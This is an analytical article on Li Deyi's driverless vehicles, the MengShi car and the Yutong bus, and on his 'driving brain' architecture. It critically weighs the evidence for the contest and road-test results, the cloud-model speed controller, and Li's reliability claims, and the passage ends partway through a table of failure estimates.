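# Li Deyi's driverless vehicle research and the "driving brain"

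## Li Deyi's driverless vehicles and the partners who built them

Li Deyi, a Chinese computer scientist and member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, led driverless vehicle projects in China in the 2010s. The two best known produced a converted sport utility vehicle, which drove itself from Beijing to Tianjin by motorway in 2012, and a Yutong bus, which drove itself between two cities in Henan province in 2015. Both used what Li calls a "driving brain", a machine core that performs the perception, memory, decision and control involved in driving, but no other functions of a human brain.

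Li took his doctorate in Britain and returned to China in 1983, when few people there expected much of artificial intelligence, according to a December 2016 profile in Zhejiang Online. He has spent much of his career on uncertainty in AI, including how to get a machine to work with loose ideas such as "close" or "fast". His cloud model is a mathematical method for converting between such ideas and numbers. The World Robot Conference's short biography, *LI Deyi*, presents the driving brain as a continuation of that work, an attempt to imitate the uncertainty in how people drive. By the time of the bus project he was president of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, and he taught part-time at Tsinghua University. Hangzhou Dianzi University's *李德毅* (2019) adds that he is a major general and director of the information science department at the National Natural Science Foundation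 of China, the state funder of basic research. His post there matters for judging the evidence, because the foundation ran the contest in which Li's car became known.

### Lidar and the automation levels

Lidar, which Li calls "laser radar" in his papers, measures distance by timing the return of laser pulses. A single-line unit scans one flat slice of the scene, so it captures only the outlines of objects at that height. Four-line and eight-line units scan several stacked slices. A 64-line unit on the roof produces a nearly complete three-dimensional picture. ITS International's *lidar technology wins big chinas autonomous vehicle challenge* describes models from the American maker Velodyne that cover the full circle around the car and refresh the view twenty times a second.

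Engineers grade driving automation on a scale drawn up by the standards body SAE, from Level 0, which is no automation, to Level 5, a car that drives itself everywhere. Dai Dunfeng, a manager at the robotaxi company Pony.ai, described the levels in between in Jiaohuidian News' *作答｜探访打造智能车辆“最强大脑”的年轻人* (2026). At Level 1 the car helps with one task. At Level 2 it controls both steering and speed, but the driver must watch the whole time. Level 3 lets the driver look away under set conditions, and Level 4 needs no attention from a driver within a limited area. The step to Level 3 is legal as much as technical. Li Jun, an automotive engineer at Tsinghua, told an industry forum that responsibility for the driving then passes from the driver to the manufacturer, according to 热点聚焦's *清华教授李骏：自动驾驶要保证全生命周期持续安全* (2026).

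Dai also said that having a safety operator aboard or not is the difference between 0 and 1. Pony.ai first tested with an empty driver's seat in Beijing at the end of 2022. Li's vehicles ran a decade earlier, and readers can conclude little from the word "driverless" without knowing who was sitting inside and what they did.

### The MengShi car

In English, the car is called MengShi, Lion 3, Fierce Lion 3 or MTU Lion III, all versions of one Chinese name meaning "fierce lion". Tsinghua University and the Army Military Transportation University in Tianjin developed it together, led by Li. The base vehicle was a black Hyundai SUV, according to eChinacities, which translated a report from the Chinese portal 163.com.

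In the configuration that Li's team later described, an eight-line lidar sat on the roof. A single-line and a four-line lidar at the front scanned for low obstacles, and another single-line lidar and a millimetre-wave radar were mounted at the rear. Three cameras at the windscreen detected traffic lights and signs, and a combined satellite and inertial unit gave the car's position. One industrial computer with a laptop-class 2.9 GHz Intel processor merged the sensor data, made the decisions, planned the path and sent commands to the pedals and steering. The team kept the ordinary controls working so that a person could still drive the car. They added an electric steering unit to the factory hydraulics and put a second, electronically controlled brake circuit in series with the original.

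The team's description of a single computer probably does not apply to the car that drove to Tianjin. Wang (2012) reported three computers in *Driverless vehicles travel road to future*, a China Daily article about that drive. The team's description also lists a 2013 version of Microsoft's programming tools, which did not exist at the time of the drive. The hardware therefore changed over the years, so the contest results and the motorway run should not be treated as results for one fixed machine.

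In *轮式机器人的实践与展望*, Li and Zheng Siyi (2015) describe the sequence of tests their team arrived at after 15 years of developing what Li prefers to call "wheeled robots". An outside body first checks how the converted car handles and whether the conversion has made it worse for a human driver. The team then tunes the control, radar and vision modules, in that order, one at a time on closed ground. Next, it tests pairs (radar with GPS, camera with GPS, radar with camera) on open roads in light traffic, and finally everything together on typical open roads. This order is meant to isolate faults, since it is hard to tell which sensor is responsible when a car misbehaves with all of them running. Li and Zheng put the hardware cost of a wheeled robot at about one million yuan, too much for an ordinary buyer.

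### The Intelligent Vehicle Future Challenge

MengShi entered this annual contest five times, from the third edition in 2011 to the seventh in 2015. By the team's own account, it came first in the fourth, sixth and seventh editions and second in the third and fifth.

Outside sources confirm part of that. Kurzweil Library's *Chinese-made unmanned vehicle passes freeway test* (2013), relaying the state news site China.org.cn, reported that the military university's car won the top prize in the fourth contest. Beijing Institute of Technology's *Scientific Research* page claims first place in the fifth for the institute's own car, Ray, which fits with MengShi coming second. The team is the only source for the two later wins, though rivals could easily expose a false claim to have won a public contest.

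The National Natural Science Foundation founded the contest in 2009, and Science and Technology Daily (2019) calls it the first driverless car competition in China. It was part of a 190-million-yuan research programme on how computers can make sense of sights and sounds, and its rules followed from that purpose. Entrants had to perceive their surroundings with cameras and other sensors, according to an article by Jingmin Xin and colleagues at Xi'an Jiaotong University, reprinted by the blogger spendergast (2014) in *China Intelligent Vehicle Future Challenge (IVFC'2014) starts in Changshu*. Xin and colleagues contrast this with foreign cars that, in their view, basically relied on GPS and electronic maps.

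*Task-Specific Performance Evaluation of UGVs* (2014) divides the driving in the 2012 edition into four tasks: perceiving the environment, driving on structured roads, driving in unstructured areas, and replanning a route while moving. The 2013 course, in Changshu, had about 18 km of suburban road and 5 km of city road. Cars had to cope with other moving vehicles, recognise traffic lights, go round roadworks and obstacles, make a U-turn, cross junctions, slow down by a school and stop for pedestrians. Judges scored safety, smartness, smoothness and speed.

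*TiEV* (2018), by a Tongji University team that joined the contest later, called it the most influential event in Chinese autonomous driving research and likened it to the DARPA Urban Challenge, the American military's 2007 race for driverless cars. The contest held its 15th edition in December 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent vehicle challenge explores multi-agent embodied interaction* (2025). Three wins and two second places in five years is therefore a strong record, though the other entrants were university and institute teams and the course was about 20 km in the only year with a published length. The Tongji team also says that its own car passed "most of the tasks" without a human stepping in, which suggests that an entrant could need some help and still place. There is no record of how many times anyone stepped in for MengShi.

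It is unclear whether MengShi carried a Velodyne lidar when it came second in 2013, which matters because Li emphasized doing without such a sensor. The team's sensor list contains no Velodyne unit. However, ITS International reported that the first eight cars to finish that year all carried Velodyne's lidar, and quoted the company's sales director calling this a vote of confidence. MengShi may have carried one for that contest, or the vendor's count may be wrong. "First to finish" may also have meant the order across the line, while the judges ranked by points. In that case, MengShi could have come second without being among the eight.

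### Beijing to Tianjin, November 2012

On 24 November 2012 the car drove 114 km of motorway from the Taihu toll station in Beijing to the Dongli toll station in Tianjin. The drive took 85 minutes, and the car reached 105 km/h. Wang's report and the one that eChinacities translated both give 36 lane changes and 30 uses of the brake, but Wang's gives 12 instances of overtaking and the translated report gives 33. The larger figure may include slower cars that MengShi passed in the next lane, since the translated report lists that as a separate test from "active passing". The researchers had planned to obstruct MengShi with a car of their own, but the weekend traffic obstructed it enough that they didn't need to.

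This journey is the best attested of Li's results. Kurzweil Library reported that outside bodies, including the National Natural Science Foundation and Beijing Institute of Technology, certified it as free of human intervention. The foundation is a less than ideal witness because it ran the contest and Li held a post there, though his biography does not date the post, so it may not have overlapped with the journey. The institute is a better witness because it was a competitor, and its car beat MengShi the following year.

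The car carried a person whom Wang called the "driver", in quotation marks, and who reportedly only typed in the destination and pressed the start button. Xu Youchun, the military university professor who ran the programme, told the Chinese press that the steering wheel did not respond to touch in autonomous mode, so the car had a button for handing control back to a human. Today this person would be called a safety operator, and they did not need to take over during the test.

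If interventions come at random at a steady rate, one 114 km run without any is still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as one every 38 km. Li told Zhejiang Online in 2016 that his team had driven the route 18 times and written 18 reports, logging every stop, turn of the wheel and press of the brake. If all 18 runs had been free of interventions, the upper bound would fall to about one every 680 km. But the press figures cover a single day, and Li did not say how often a human had taken over on the other runs. Since the team repeated the route so many times, it was presumably fixing problems between runs.

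Li was proudest of the equipment. In the same interview, he said the press marvelled that the car drove itself, when the remarkable thing was that it did so using fairly simple radar, without an American 64-line lidar on its roof. The published sensor list supports him, since no unit on it has more than eight lines. It is harder to say whether the driving brain deserves the credit, because motorways have no traffic lights, junctions or pedestrians, and a car can manage with simpler sensors there more easily than on other roads.

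### The Yutong bus

The bus trial included some conditions that the motorway test had lacked. On 29 August 2015, a Yutong bus drove 32.6 km in ordinary traffic along the intercity road from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng, passing through 26 sets of traffic lights and reaching a top speed of 68 km/h. Yutong (2015) announced that the bus had changed lanes, overtaken and responded to the lights "without any human assistance". Xinhua's *Trial operation of driverless bus successful in China* (2015) describes the vehicle as a 10.5-metre hybrid with two cameras, four lidars, millimetre-wave radar and an integrated navigation system. Yutong had begun the work in 2012.

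The evidence for the bus is thinner than for the car. Xinhua attributed the results to Yutong, and the trade site Driverless Future, which called the bus a prototype and the drive a significant accomplishment, worked from the company's press release and video. No outside certifier is named. Yutong did not say how many practice runs came first or whether a safety driver was aboard. Its deputy chief engineer, Tang Wang, told Xinhua that the bus could be switched between driverless and manual mode, so it at least had a place for a driver. By the same arithmetic as before, handling all 26 sets of traffic lights correctly cannot rule out an error rate of one in nine.

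Yutong also called it the world's first driverless bus. That depends on what counts as a bus, since Li mentioned in 2016 that some British airports already had driverless shuttles. Tang said that the bus needed better technology and a change in the law before it could enter service, and that it had three more stages of development to go through.

In December 2016 the transport minister, Li Xiaopeng, rode in a Yutong driverless bus at 40 km/h around a 2.02 km test track in Beijing, as Yutong (2016) reported. The bus changed lanes and stopped at set points. The track was an easier setting than the road to Kaifeng.

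That same month, Li Deyi told Zhejiang Online that he and Yutong had a driverless bus running a fixed route as a staff shuttle inside the company's new-energy vehicle plant in Zhengzhou. He presented this as a driverless vehicle already in use. Li is the only source for the claim, and Yutong's announcement about the minister's ride, from the same weeks, does not mention a shuttle. It is not known how many people the bus carried or whether an attendant rode along. Driving a fixed route on private ground, where the owner controls the traffic, is also much easier than driving on a public road.

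### Who contributed what

Press reports from 2012 attribute the car to the military university. Wang named Xu as the person in charge, and the eChinacities translation presents Li as an academician commenting at the test site. Li's team later described MengShi as a joint development of the two universities under his leadership. Both accounts could be true if Xu ran the vehicle programme in Tianjin while Li set its overall design, but no source explicitly describes this division. The sources are least clear about Tsinghua's contribution. The team list for the 2013 contest has Tsinghua and the Military Transportation University as separate entrants, so Tsinghua entered its own car despite the partnership on MengShi.

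The Beijing Institute of Electronic System Engineering appears only in the author affiliations of papers. *Technology of intelligent driving radar perception based on driving brain* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) lists it alongside Tsinghua and the military academy. Li's co-author Zheng was affiliated with the China Institute of Electronic System Engineering, which may be the same body. This suggests that the institute took part in the research, but there is no sign that it built or ran a vehicle. The evidence for Beihang University's involvement is weaker still. Its research portal lists the 2017 paper but marks it as "externally published", the usual label for work that a researcher did elsewhere.

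Yutong supplied the bus and ran the publicity. The company credited Li and other experts it did not name with helping to develop the bus. It divided the driving system into a master controller, a sensing system and a control system, which it compared to the brain, senses and limbs. Li's team reported that the bus ran on the driving brain framework, so Li's contribution was most likely in the master controller, though Yutong did not say who wrote which part.

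After 2016 the record of Li's work is mostly papers. *人工智能的回顾与展望* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2018), a review of AI research that Li co-wrote, gives his affiliation as the Chinese military's Academy of Military Sciences. The dblp bibliography lists him as co-author of several vehicle papers in 2021. One of them, "Future vehicles: interactive wheeled robots", uses his old name for the driverless car. Others deal with merging at motorway on-ramps and with sharpening the picture from a mechanical lidar, which is one way to avoid needing a more expensive sensor.

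## How the driving brain works

### Separating driving from the rest of thought

Li starts from the idea that a machine can drive without having a whole artificial mind. *A study on key technologies of unmanned driving* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2016), which Li co-wrote, argues that machines are far from simulating everything a human brain does, but that engineers can "peel" driving away from a person's other mental activities and reproduce only that. The paper calls driving low-level, complicated and long-lasting work, which suits a machine that never tires or gets distracted. In a talk at the Chinese internet company Baidu, Li doubted that his audience would live to see an entire brain simulated, but thought a driving brain was feasible, much like a "brain" that only plays Go, according to Alibaba Cloud's rough translation, *Thinking of unmanned vehicle technology*.

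The driving brain takes over seeing, hearing, attention, memory and decision-making. A separate control system, which the 2016 paper compares to the cerebellum, coordinates the steering and pedals. Li leaves out emotion because anxiety and fear make people drive worse. Personality is reduced to a few parameters that set the driving style.

This premise is easier to accept for a motorway than for a residential street. A driver who slows down because a ball rolled into the road is using knowledge about children, which isn't really knowledge about driving. In Li's design, engineers have to anticipate such cases and supply the knowledge as rules or stored experience.

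### One cycle, from sensors to pedals

Li divides driving into a perceptual space, a cognitive space and a physical space, and the car cycles continuously through all three. In the perceptual space, the sensors fill buffers with raw data, and new data soon overwrites old. Li's team likens these buffers to human sensory memory, which takes in a lot but keeps it very briefly. Processing software then picks out what matters for driving (lane lines, traffic lights, signs, vehicles, pedestrians, the car's own position) and discards the rest.

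The selected information goes into the common data pool, a shared description of the current traffic situation. The pool belongs to the cognitive space and corresponds to working memory. Long-term memory consists of a driving map, which records lane widths, signs and fixed obstacles, and a set of models for manoeuvres such as following a car or changing lanes. The software uses the car's position and heading to find the relevant part of the map and merges it with the live sensor results in the pool.

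The decision module reads the pool, applies traffic rules and stored experience, chooses a manoeuvre, and plans a path and speed. In the physical space, the control system turns that plan into steering, throttle and braking. As the car moves, the sensors register the new situation and the loop starts again.

Some information also flows back from the pool to the sensor software, which uses it to choose where to search. Zhang, Gao and colleagues give the example of Google's car in *Technology and Application of Intelligent Driving Based on Visual Perception*. Its map gave the position and height of every traffic light, so the car could calculate where a light should appear in the camera image and search only that area.

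The driving brain resembles a human brain mostly in this layout. In *脑认知的形式化*, an essay on describing brain cognition formally, Li (2015) argued that human memory computes and simplifies as it stores. He criticised ordinary computers for separating storage, computation and interaction, and proposed special chips for the driving brain. But MengShi's single industrial computer had the same separation.

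### The common format

To fill the pool, the software needs all the sensor results in one format, which Li calls the formal language of driving cognition. Zhang and colleagues define it as a circular grid centred on the car. Lines radiating from the car divide the grid by angle, and rings divide it by distance. The ring radii grow exponentially, so cells near the car are small and distant ones are large. For example, if each ring were 10% farther out than the last, a cell 5 m away would be half a metre deep and one 50 m away would be 5 m deep. Since a car can't move sideways, the team trimmed the circle to a strip reaching 20 m to either side.

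Engineers can display one kind of information at a time, such as road markings, in layers that the team calls "CT figures". One published layer has a stop line about 6 m ahead of the car and a pedestrian crossing close to it. The cells there are too coarse to separate the crossing's stripes, which merge into a single block. According to the paper, this doesn't affect the decision, which seems right because the car needs to detect the crossing but not count its stripes. Still, the designers had to judge in advance that the lost detail was harmless, and every other simplification in the format depends on a similar judgement.

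### Planning the route and the local path

In Li's design, the car plans each journey in two stages. It first plans the route on a fixed map with ordinary x and y coordinates, taking road conditions into account. Li's example of a human doing this is a taxi driver who refuses a fare at rush hour. The car then plans its local path in real time, and may depart slightly from the route if something is in the way. Local planning uses coordinates centred on the moving car, so the software must keep converting the route into them.

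To convert a point, the software subtracts the car's position, rotates the result by the car's heading, and replaces the distance *r* with the logarithm ln(*r*/*r*₀), where *r*₀ is the radius of the innermost ring. Equal steps on this scale represent equal ratios of distance, so the stretch from 5 to 10 m ahead takes up as many rings as the stretch from 50 to 100 m.

In the Baidu talk, Li justified the logarithm with a law of psychophysics, saying that all human sensations, including sight, hearing and touch, are proportional to the logarithm of the physical quantity. That law is only approximate, and it describes how strong a stimulus feels, not how a car should plan its path. A more convincing argument is the practical one that an error of 30 cm matters a lot when passing a parked car and very little at 80 m, and that coarse distant cells reduce computation. This argument weakens at motorway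 speeds, because a car travelling at 105 km/h, MengShi's top speed on the way to Tianjin, covers 80 m in under three seconds.

Later research supports the choice of car-centred coordinates more than that of a grid. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CogDrive*, explain that such coordinates help a system learn to predict movement, because a situation looks the same wherever it occurs on the map. When several vehicles interact, most recent systems use separate coordinates for each one. The paper also reports that grids take a lot of computation to process and capture long-distance interactions poorly, and that most systems now represent roads and movements as lines instead.

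### Replacing a lidar with a camera

The main practical benefit Li claims for the common format is that engineers can change the sensors without rewriting the decision software. A simple case in the camera paper by Zhang and colleagues shows how this would work. On an unpaved road, at no more than 20 km/h, their software analyzes only the first 10 m ahead. A camera estimates how far the road extends to the left and right of the car, which gives a rectangle 10 m long. A lidar then detects any obstacles inside the rectangle, and the software cuts it off at the nearest one.

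If the road extends 1.5 m to the left and 2 m to the right, and there is a rock 7 m ahead, the decision module receives a drivable rectangle 3.5 m wide and 7 m long. If engineers replace the lidar with a pair of cameras, they have to calibrate the cameras and need new software to match the two images and calculate distance from the shift between them. If this works, the result is the same rectangle. The decision module receives this rectangle rather than laser points or pixels, so its code can stay the same.

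The new cameras may still do the job worse. The same paper describes two-camera obstacle detection as relatively weak because of its limited range and precision. If low sun makes the cameras miss the rock, the module will still receive a correctly formatted 10 m rectangle. It could allow for this only if the format also included an estimate of how reliable each measurement was. Li's team claims only that changing sensors has no direct effect on decisions as long as the driving information remains complete, but that condition is hard to meet, and meeting it is most of the work of replacing a sensor.

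Li and Gao (2018) make portability their central claim in *A Hardware Platform Framework for an Intelligent Vehicle Based on a Driving Brain*. Their paper describes MengShi with an eight-line lidar on the roof and three cameras, while a 2017 paper from the same group describes it with a 32-line lidar and seven cameras. This suggests that the team could change sensors, but neither paper reports how much software they had to rewrite or whether the car drove equally well afterwards.

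### What the car learned from people

Li wanted the driving brain to learn from human drivers, though not mainly by training a neural network to copy them. In the Baidu talk he suggested storing the paths that drivers commonly take through a junction, so that the car could follow them like a reflex. Engineers can also adjust the parameters of the models for following and overtaking to make the driving style more cautious or more assertive. The most developed method is Li's cloud model.

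The cloud model describes a vague concept with three parameters. Expectation (*Ex*) is its most typical value, entropy (*En*) is how widely the values spread, and hyper-entropy (*He*) is how uncertain that spread is. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Longitudinal Control for Mengshi Autonomous Vehicle via Gauss Cloud Model*, set out the procedure for generating examples of a concept:

1. Draw a random number *En′* from a normal distribution with mean *En* and standard deviation *He*.
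2. Draw a value *x* from a normal distribution with mean *Ex* and standard deviation *En′*.
3. Calculate how well *x* fits the concept: *m* = exp(−(*x* − *Ex*)² / (2*En′*²)).
4. Repeat to get as many examples, or "cloud drops", as needed.

To use invented numbers, "a safe following distance" on a motorway might have *Ex* = 50 m, *En* = 8 m and *He* = 1 m. If the first draw gives *En′* = 9 and the second gives *x* = 59, the fit is exp(−81/162), or about 0.61. If *En′* were 7 instead, the fit of 59 m would be exp(−81/98), or about 0.44. Ordinary fuzzy logic would give 59 m one fixed fit, but the cloud model lets it vary, as people's judgements do. If *He* is zero, this variation disappears and the values follow an ordinary normal distribution.

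The team used this to control MengShi's speed. They recorded pedal position, speed, acceleration and target speed once a second, four hours a day for a month, which produced more than 400,000 records. They defined five concepts for the gap between target and actual speed, from strongly negative to strongly positive, and five for acceleration. The controller calculates how well the current gap fits its concept, then finds an acceleration that fits the paired concept equally well. Inverting the formula above gives *a* = *Ex* ± *En′*√(−2 ln *m*), where *Ex* and *En′* now describe the acceleration concept. The sign depends on whether the speed gap is above or below its concept's typical value.

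The controller has three parameters for each of ten concepts, so there are only 30 numbers to set. The team acknowledges that it chose the speed and acceleration classes from experience and did not validate them. "Learning from human drivers" therefore meant using driving records to help tune a small set of hand-designed rules.

The controller ran on the real car on the motorway between Beijing and Tianjin. In one test the car drove 105 km automatically at an average of 87 km/h. A person drove it past an accident, and the team also reports a human intervention at roadworks. The air temperature was 32 °C, so this was not the famous run of November 2012, but it shows that not all of the team's drives on this route were free of interventions. The car also carried the 32-line lidar, so Li's pride in using simple sensors can't apply to every motorway drive.

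Gao, Zhang and colleagues report good control of speed and acceleration, though they acknowledge heavy traffic made the ride less comfortable. They say their controller differs from standard ones because its output can vary, but they didn't run a standard controller for comparison. This variation may not be an advantage in a car, because passengers want a smooth ride and a controller is easier to test if it responds the same way every time.

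The team built a steering controller on the same principle, so the cloud model was used in actual driving. There is no published test of the stored junction paths or the style parameters. *Research of Intelligent Vehicle Variable Granularity Evaluation Based on Cloud Model* (2016) instead uses the method to turn qualitative judgements of an intelligent vehicle into numerical grades.

### Learning Tianjin in two days

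Li expected the driving brain's long-term memory to let a car learn a new city much faster than a person could. In 2016 he told Zhejiang Online that a taxi driver who knows Beijing by heart would need at least two years to learn Tianjin equally well, but a car might do it in about two days if Li swapped its driving memory. The same car could then learn Chongqing, Chicago or New York.

This is plausible for the map, because copying a file is quick, but somebody has to make the map first. Li complained in the Baidu talk that detailed road maps barely existed in China, and that the city transport officials he had asked didn't know the width of their own main roads. His two days therefore leave out most of the work. An experienced taxi driver also knows things that a map of lanes and signs doesn't include, such as where people tend to cross against the lights. Li reported no test of the claim.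 Easy copying also isn't unique to the driving brain, since engineers can copy any other driving software just as easily, including a trained neural network.

### Does the architecture help?

Li and Gao support their design with MengShi's contest results and the drives to Tianjin and Kaifeng. These are good evidence that a car with this architecture can drive, but much weaker evidence that the architecture made it drive better, because the paper doesn't compare the car with and without the driving brain, and rival teams completed the same contests with their own software.

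The mileage figures in the 2016 paper are also inconclusive. Zhang and colleagues report 20 experiments between Beijing and Tianjin totaling 20,000 km, but 20 return trips of 114 km each way come to less than 5,000 km.

The team could have run a better and fairly simple test by changing one sensor, driving the same course before and after, and recording the interventions and how much software they had to rewrite. They could then have repeated it with a car whose decision module read the sensors directly.

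*Embodied Cognition Augmented End2End Autonomous Driving* (2025) comes closer to this standard. It found that adding data on human driving cognition to existing planning systems improved planning. Ablation studies, which remove one component at a time to see what it contributes, confirmed that the cognition data helped. This supports Li's general idea that human driving cognition is worth imitating, but not his separation of modules, because the systems were end-to-end.

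### End-to-end driving and large models

In end-to-end driving, one trained neural network maps sensor data to a path or to control commands. *Towards Driving Agents*, a 2026 survey by Liu, Fang and colleagues, describes a profound shift away from separate modules and toward this approach. The main attraction is that engineers don't have to decide in advance what the decision stage needs to know. Training can preserve a useful detail, such as a cyclist's wobble, even if nobody thought to specify it.

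If Li's car fails to brake, engineers can check whether the obstacle was in the common data pool, and so whether to blame perception or the decision. A purely end-to-end network has no such checkpoint, so its failures are harder to explain. Liu and colleagues also find that end-to-end models trained on examples are weak at causal reasoning.

Large language models are a more direct challenge to Li's premise. According to Liu and colleagues, their main strength for driving is the general knowledge and common sense that Li wanted to leave out. A model with general knowledge about children and balls may not need a special rule for a ball in the road. But early systems of this kind relied on a written description of the scene, so, as with Li's common format, the model couldn't use anything the description omitted. They also couldn't control a vehicle precisely.

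Newer models connect images, language and driving actions in one system, which removes that bottleneck. Liu and colleagues judge that these models still need advances in safety, interpretability and computing before large-scale, highly reliable commercial use. World models, which predict how the surrounding traffic will develop, have also not yet passed the strict validation required for vehicles.

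Some researchers still design their systems around human cognition. *Brain-inspired cognitive model with attention for self-driving cars*, published by IEEE Brain, argues that existing driving systems reproduce human driving cognition poorly, and proposes a model based on attention. In its simulations, obstacles appear 50 to 200 m from the car at random times.

Huang and colleagues offer a compromise that is closer to Li's design. Their system, CogDrive, uses a trained network to predict how other road users will move, but explicitly classifies each interaction as yielding, neutral or aggressive. A separate planner then chooses a short initial path that is safe under all the predictions, with different continuations depending on what the others do. Huang and colleagues reason that purely learned systems often miss rare but dangerous behaviour, while rule-based ones adapt poorly to complicated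 interactions. CogDrive keeps a description that engineers can inspect, as Li wanted, but learns much of it from data. It beat earlier methods on recorded traffic and drove stably in simulation. Li's papers lack such measured comparisons, but they draw on driving on real roads, which CogDrive's evaluation did not include.

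## What Li said driverless cars require

Li thought driverless cars would need more than a driving brain. In his talk at Baidu and his 2015 article with Zheng, he also called for vehicles engineered for mass production, detailed maps or roads that machines can read, and controls that let both a person and a machine drive. He argued from a short calculation that such vehicles would be far safer than human drivers, but the calculation has held up less well than most of his practical conditions.

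### Cognition as well as sensors

Li's first principle is that no sensor or combination of sensors is perfect. In the Baidu talk, which Alibaba Cloud carries in translation, he imagined an engineer putting more than 100 sensors on one car. The equipment would take up more space, use more power and need more maintenance. He also complained about designs that put 1.2 million yuan of sensors on a 200,000 yuan car.

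Li proposed combining sensor results with the car's existing knowledge and never letting a single sensor control the driving directly. The decision module therefore reads the common data pool. Li and Zheng add that memory matters more than computation, because experience makes people drive very differently on familiar roads than on unfamiliar ones.

Memory can fill some of the gaps in what a car's sensors detect. A car with a junction stored in its memory can slow down for it even if the sun hides the traffic light. But only the sensors can detect a pedestrian who has just stepped off the kerb. The principle is therefore a good reason to use several kinds of sensor, but a weaker reason to expect cognition to make up for poor ones.

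### Vehicles built for mass production

Li told the Baidu audience that fitting sensors to a car was child's play ("pediatrics" in the translation) unless the result could be mass-produced. He said Google was proud of making 200 cars without steering wheels, but carmakers had spent 130 years learning to build reliably at scale. One fault could force them to recall hundreds of thousands of vehicles, and he doubted that internet companies were ready for that.

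By 2015 Li and Zheng considered converted cars on closed roads outdated, since no customer would buy an expensive test car that engineers had handled roughly. This criticism applied to Li's own method, because MengShi was a converted SUV. The Yutong bus came closer to what he wanted because a manufacturer was involved from the start.

He was less consistent about how big a change this would be. At Baidu he recommended improving ordinary cars step by step, with functions such as fatigue warnings and automatic parking, and said revolutions in the industry were too difficult. The 2015 article, however, calls the wheeled robot a disruptive creation.

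China's private cars have mostly followed the gradual route. According to Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles* (2026), 70.5% of passenger vehicles had Level 2 driver assistance in 2026, and the first Level 3 cars had begun operating on public roads in designated areas.

### Detailed maps or readable roads

Li wanted maps accurate to the centimetre that showed lane widths, slopes, crossings, driving restrictions and current roadworks. He knew how much work this involved because his brother, Li Deren, is a surveying specialist. As an alternative, he proposed putting two-dimensional codes on road markings, so that a passing car could read its exact position and the meaning of the marking. "The best map is the road!" he said. He saw no reason to make sensors read traffic signs that people already struggle to read.

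The codes would solve the problem of matching the car's position to a map, but somebody would have to install them on every road and replace them when they wore out. Snow would hide them. They also couldn't show temporary obstacles, so the car would still need the same sensors.

Li and Zheng were more cautious, writing that digital roads would help but that research should concentrate on the vehicle. They also suggested making maps more cheaply by having every driverless car survey the road as it drove, which would keep the map up to date. China has since placed more emphasis on the road. Zhang Jian, Liu Xiaolong and colleagues (2026), in *自动驾驶发展现状及趋势*, describe two main approaches. Europe and America lead one, which puts the intelligence mostly in the vehicle, while the Chinese approach connects vehicles, roads and cloud computing.

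### The rider and the horse

Li called his design for the controls "dual driving and dual control". He disliked a "cold switch", in which either the person or the machine drives and the other does nothing. He wanted the automatic system to keep working quietly while a person drove, and he wanted the person to be able to step in at any time. He therefore advised against rushing to remove the steering wheel.

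Li compared this to a rider and a horse. The horse knows the way and watches its own footing, but it listens to the rider. Yu Kai, who led Baidu's driverless project, agreed with him and made a similar comparison in the South China Morning Post article *Baidu's Yu Kai talks autonomous cars, artificial intelligence and the future*. Li and Zheng extend the comparison to emergencies. A good horse carries an injured rider home, and they say a wheeled robot should likewise take a driver who falls ill to hospital.

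The comparison doesn't settle what happens when the driver's and the car's decisions conflict. Li and Zheng say that a person must be able to intervene "reasonably", but not who decides what is reasonable. The car could crash if it obeys a driver who wakes with a start at 100 km/h and jerks the wheel, but it could kill a child if it ignores a driver who has seen the child when the sensors haven't. This question didn't arise with MengShi's handover button in 2012, but the button was close to the cold switch Li objected to.

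Li took a firm position on handovers in the other direction, from machine to person, telling a Shanghai conference in 2019 that companies should mass-produce only Level 4 vehicles and keep Level 3 for research (TechNode, 2019). This is compatible with dual control, which lets a person take over but doesn't depend on it. A Level 3 car relies on the driver, who may have stopped watching the road, to take over on request. According to slides from the University of Tsukuba, a car at 120 km/h travels 333 m in the ten seconds after such a request, while the driver has to work out what is happening and take control.

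China has not followed Li's advice. It gave two Level 3 models conditional approval in 2025, according to *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (Cheng, 2026). China's new safety standard requires Level 3 cars to monitor whether the driver is ready to take over. Monitoring can detect a sleeping driver, but it can't give an alert driver more than ten seconds to take over.

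### Testing in thirds

Li and Zheng's step-by-step testing sequence came from frustration at contests and test grounds, where cars misbehaved in strange ways that kept coming back. They count its stages in thirds, after a first check of the converted vehicle:

| Stage | What the testers check | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Converted vehicle | Handling, response to the driving brain's commands, and whether a person can still drive normally | Test by an outside body |
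| One third | Control, then radar, then cameras, each separately | Closed roads |
| Two thirds | Radar with GPS, camera with GPS, radar with camera | Open roads, light traffic |
| Three thirds | The full system | Typical open roads |

If a car wanders in its lane and also when following a preset path on a closed road, the fault is probably in the controller. If it wanders only when engineers combine the camera with GPS, they should look at how the software reconciles the two positions.

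The sequence is a sensible way to find faults, but Li and Zheng don't say how far a car must drive, or how rarely it must fail, before it moves to the next stage. The outside body tests only the converted vehicle, and the developers judge the automatic driving themselves.

### One failure in a million

Li and Zheng estimate that even an experienced professional driver fails about once in 1,000, and that aircraft fail about once in a million. If satellite, camera and radar navigation each fail once in 100, they write, a car using all three together would in theory fail once in a million. They conclude that a wheeled robot can roughly match an aircraft's reliability and is two or three orders of magnitude more reliable than a human driver.

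The calculation is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001. It requires the three methods to fail independently, so that a camera failure doesn't make a radar failure more likely. It also requires the car to identify which method is right, because one correct answer doesn't help if the car follows a wrong one.

It is easy to tell which method is right when a failure is obvious, as when a satellite receiver loses its signal in a tunnel. But a receiver that picks up signals reflected from tall buildings may give a precise but wrong position. Aircraft have this problem too. The University of Tsukuba slides cite Air France flight 447, whose autopilot disconnected at high altitude because its airspeed readings conflicted. The pilots then responded wrongly, and the aircraft crashed.

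One solution is for the car to accept whatever two of the three methods agree on. This fails if at least two are wrong. The probability of that is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 3 in 10,000, which is about 300 times Li and Zheng's figure.

The three methods also probably don't fail independently. Heavy rain can blind a camera and weaken a lidar at once, and a crash of MengShi's single computer would have disabled everything. Suppose each method fails with a probability of 0.01, and 5% of those failures have a common cause that disables all three. All three then fail together with a probability of about 0.05 × 0.01, or 5 in 10,000, and adding a fourth sensor with the same weakness wouldn't reduce that risk.

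| Assumptions | Failures per million |
|---|---:|
| Independent failures, and the car knows which method is right | 1 |
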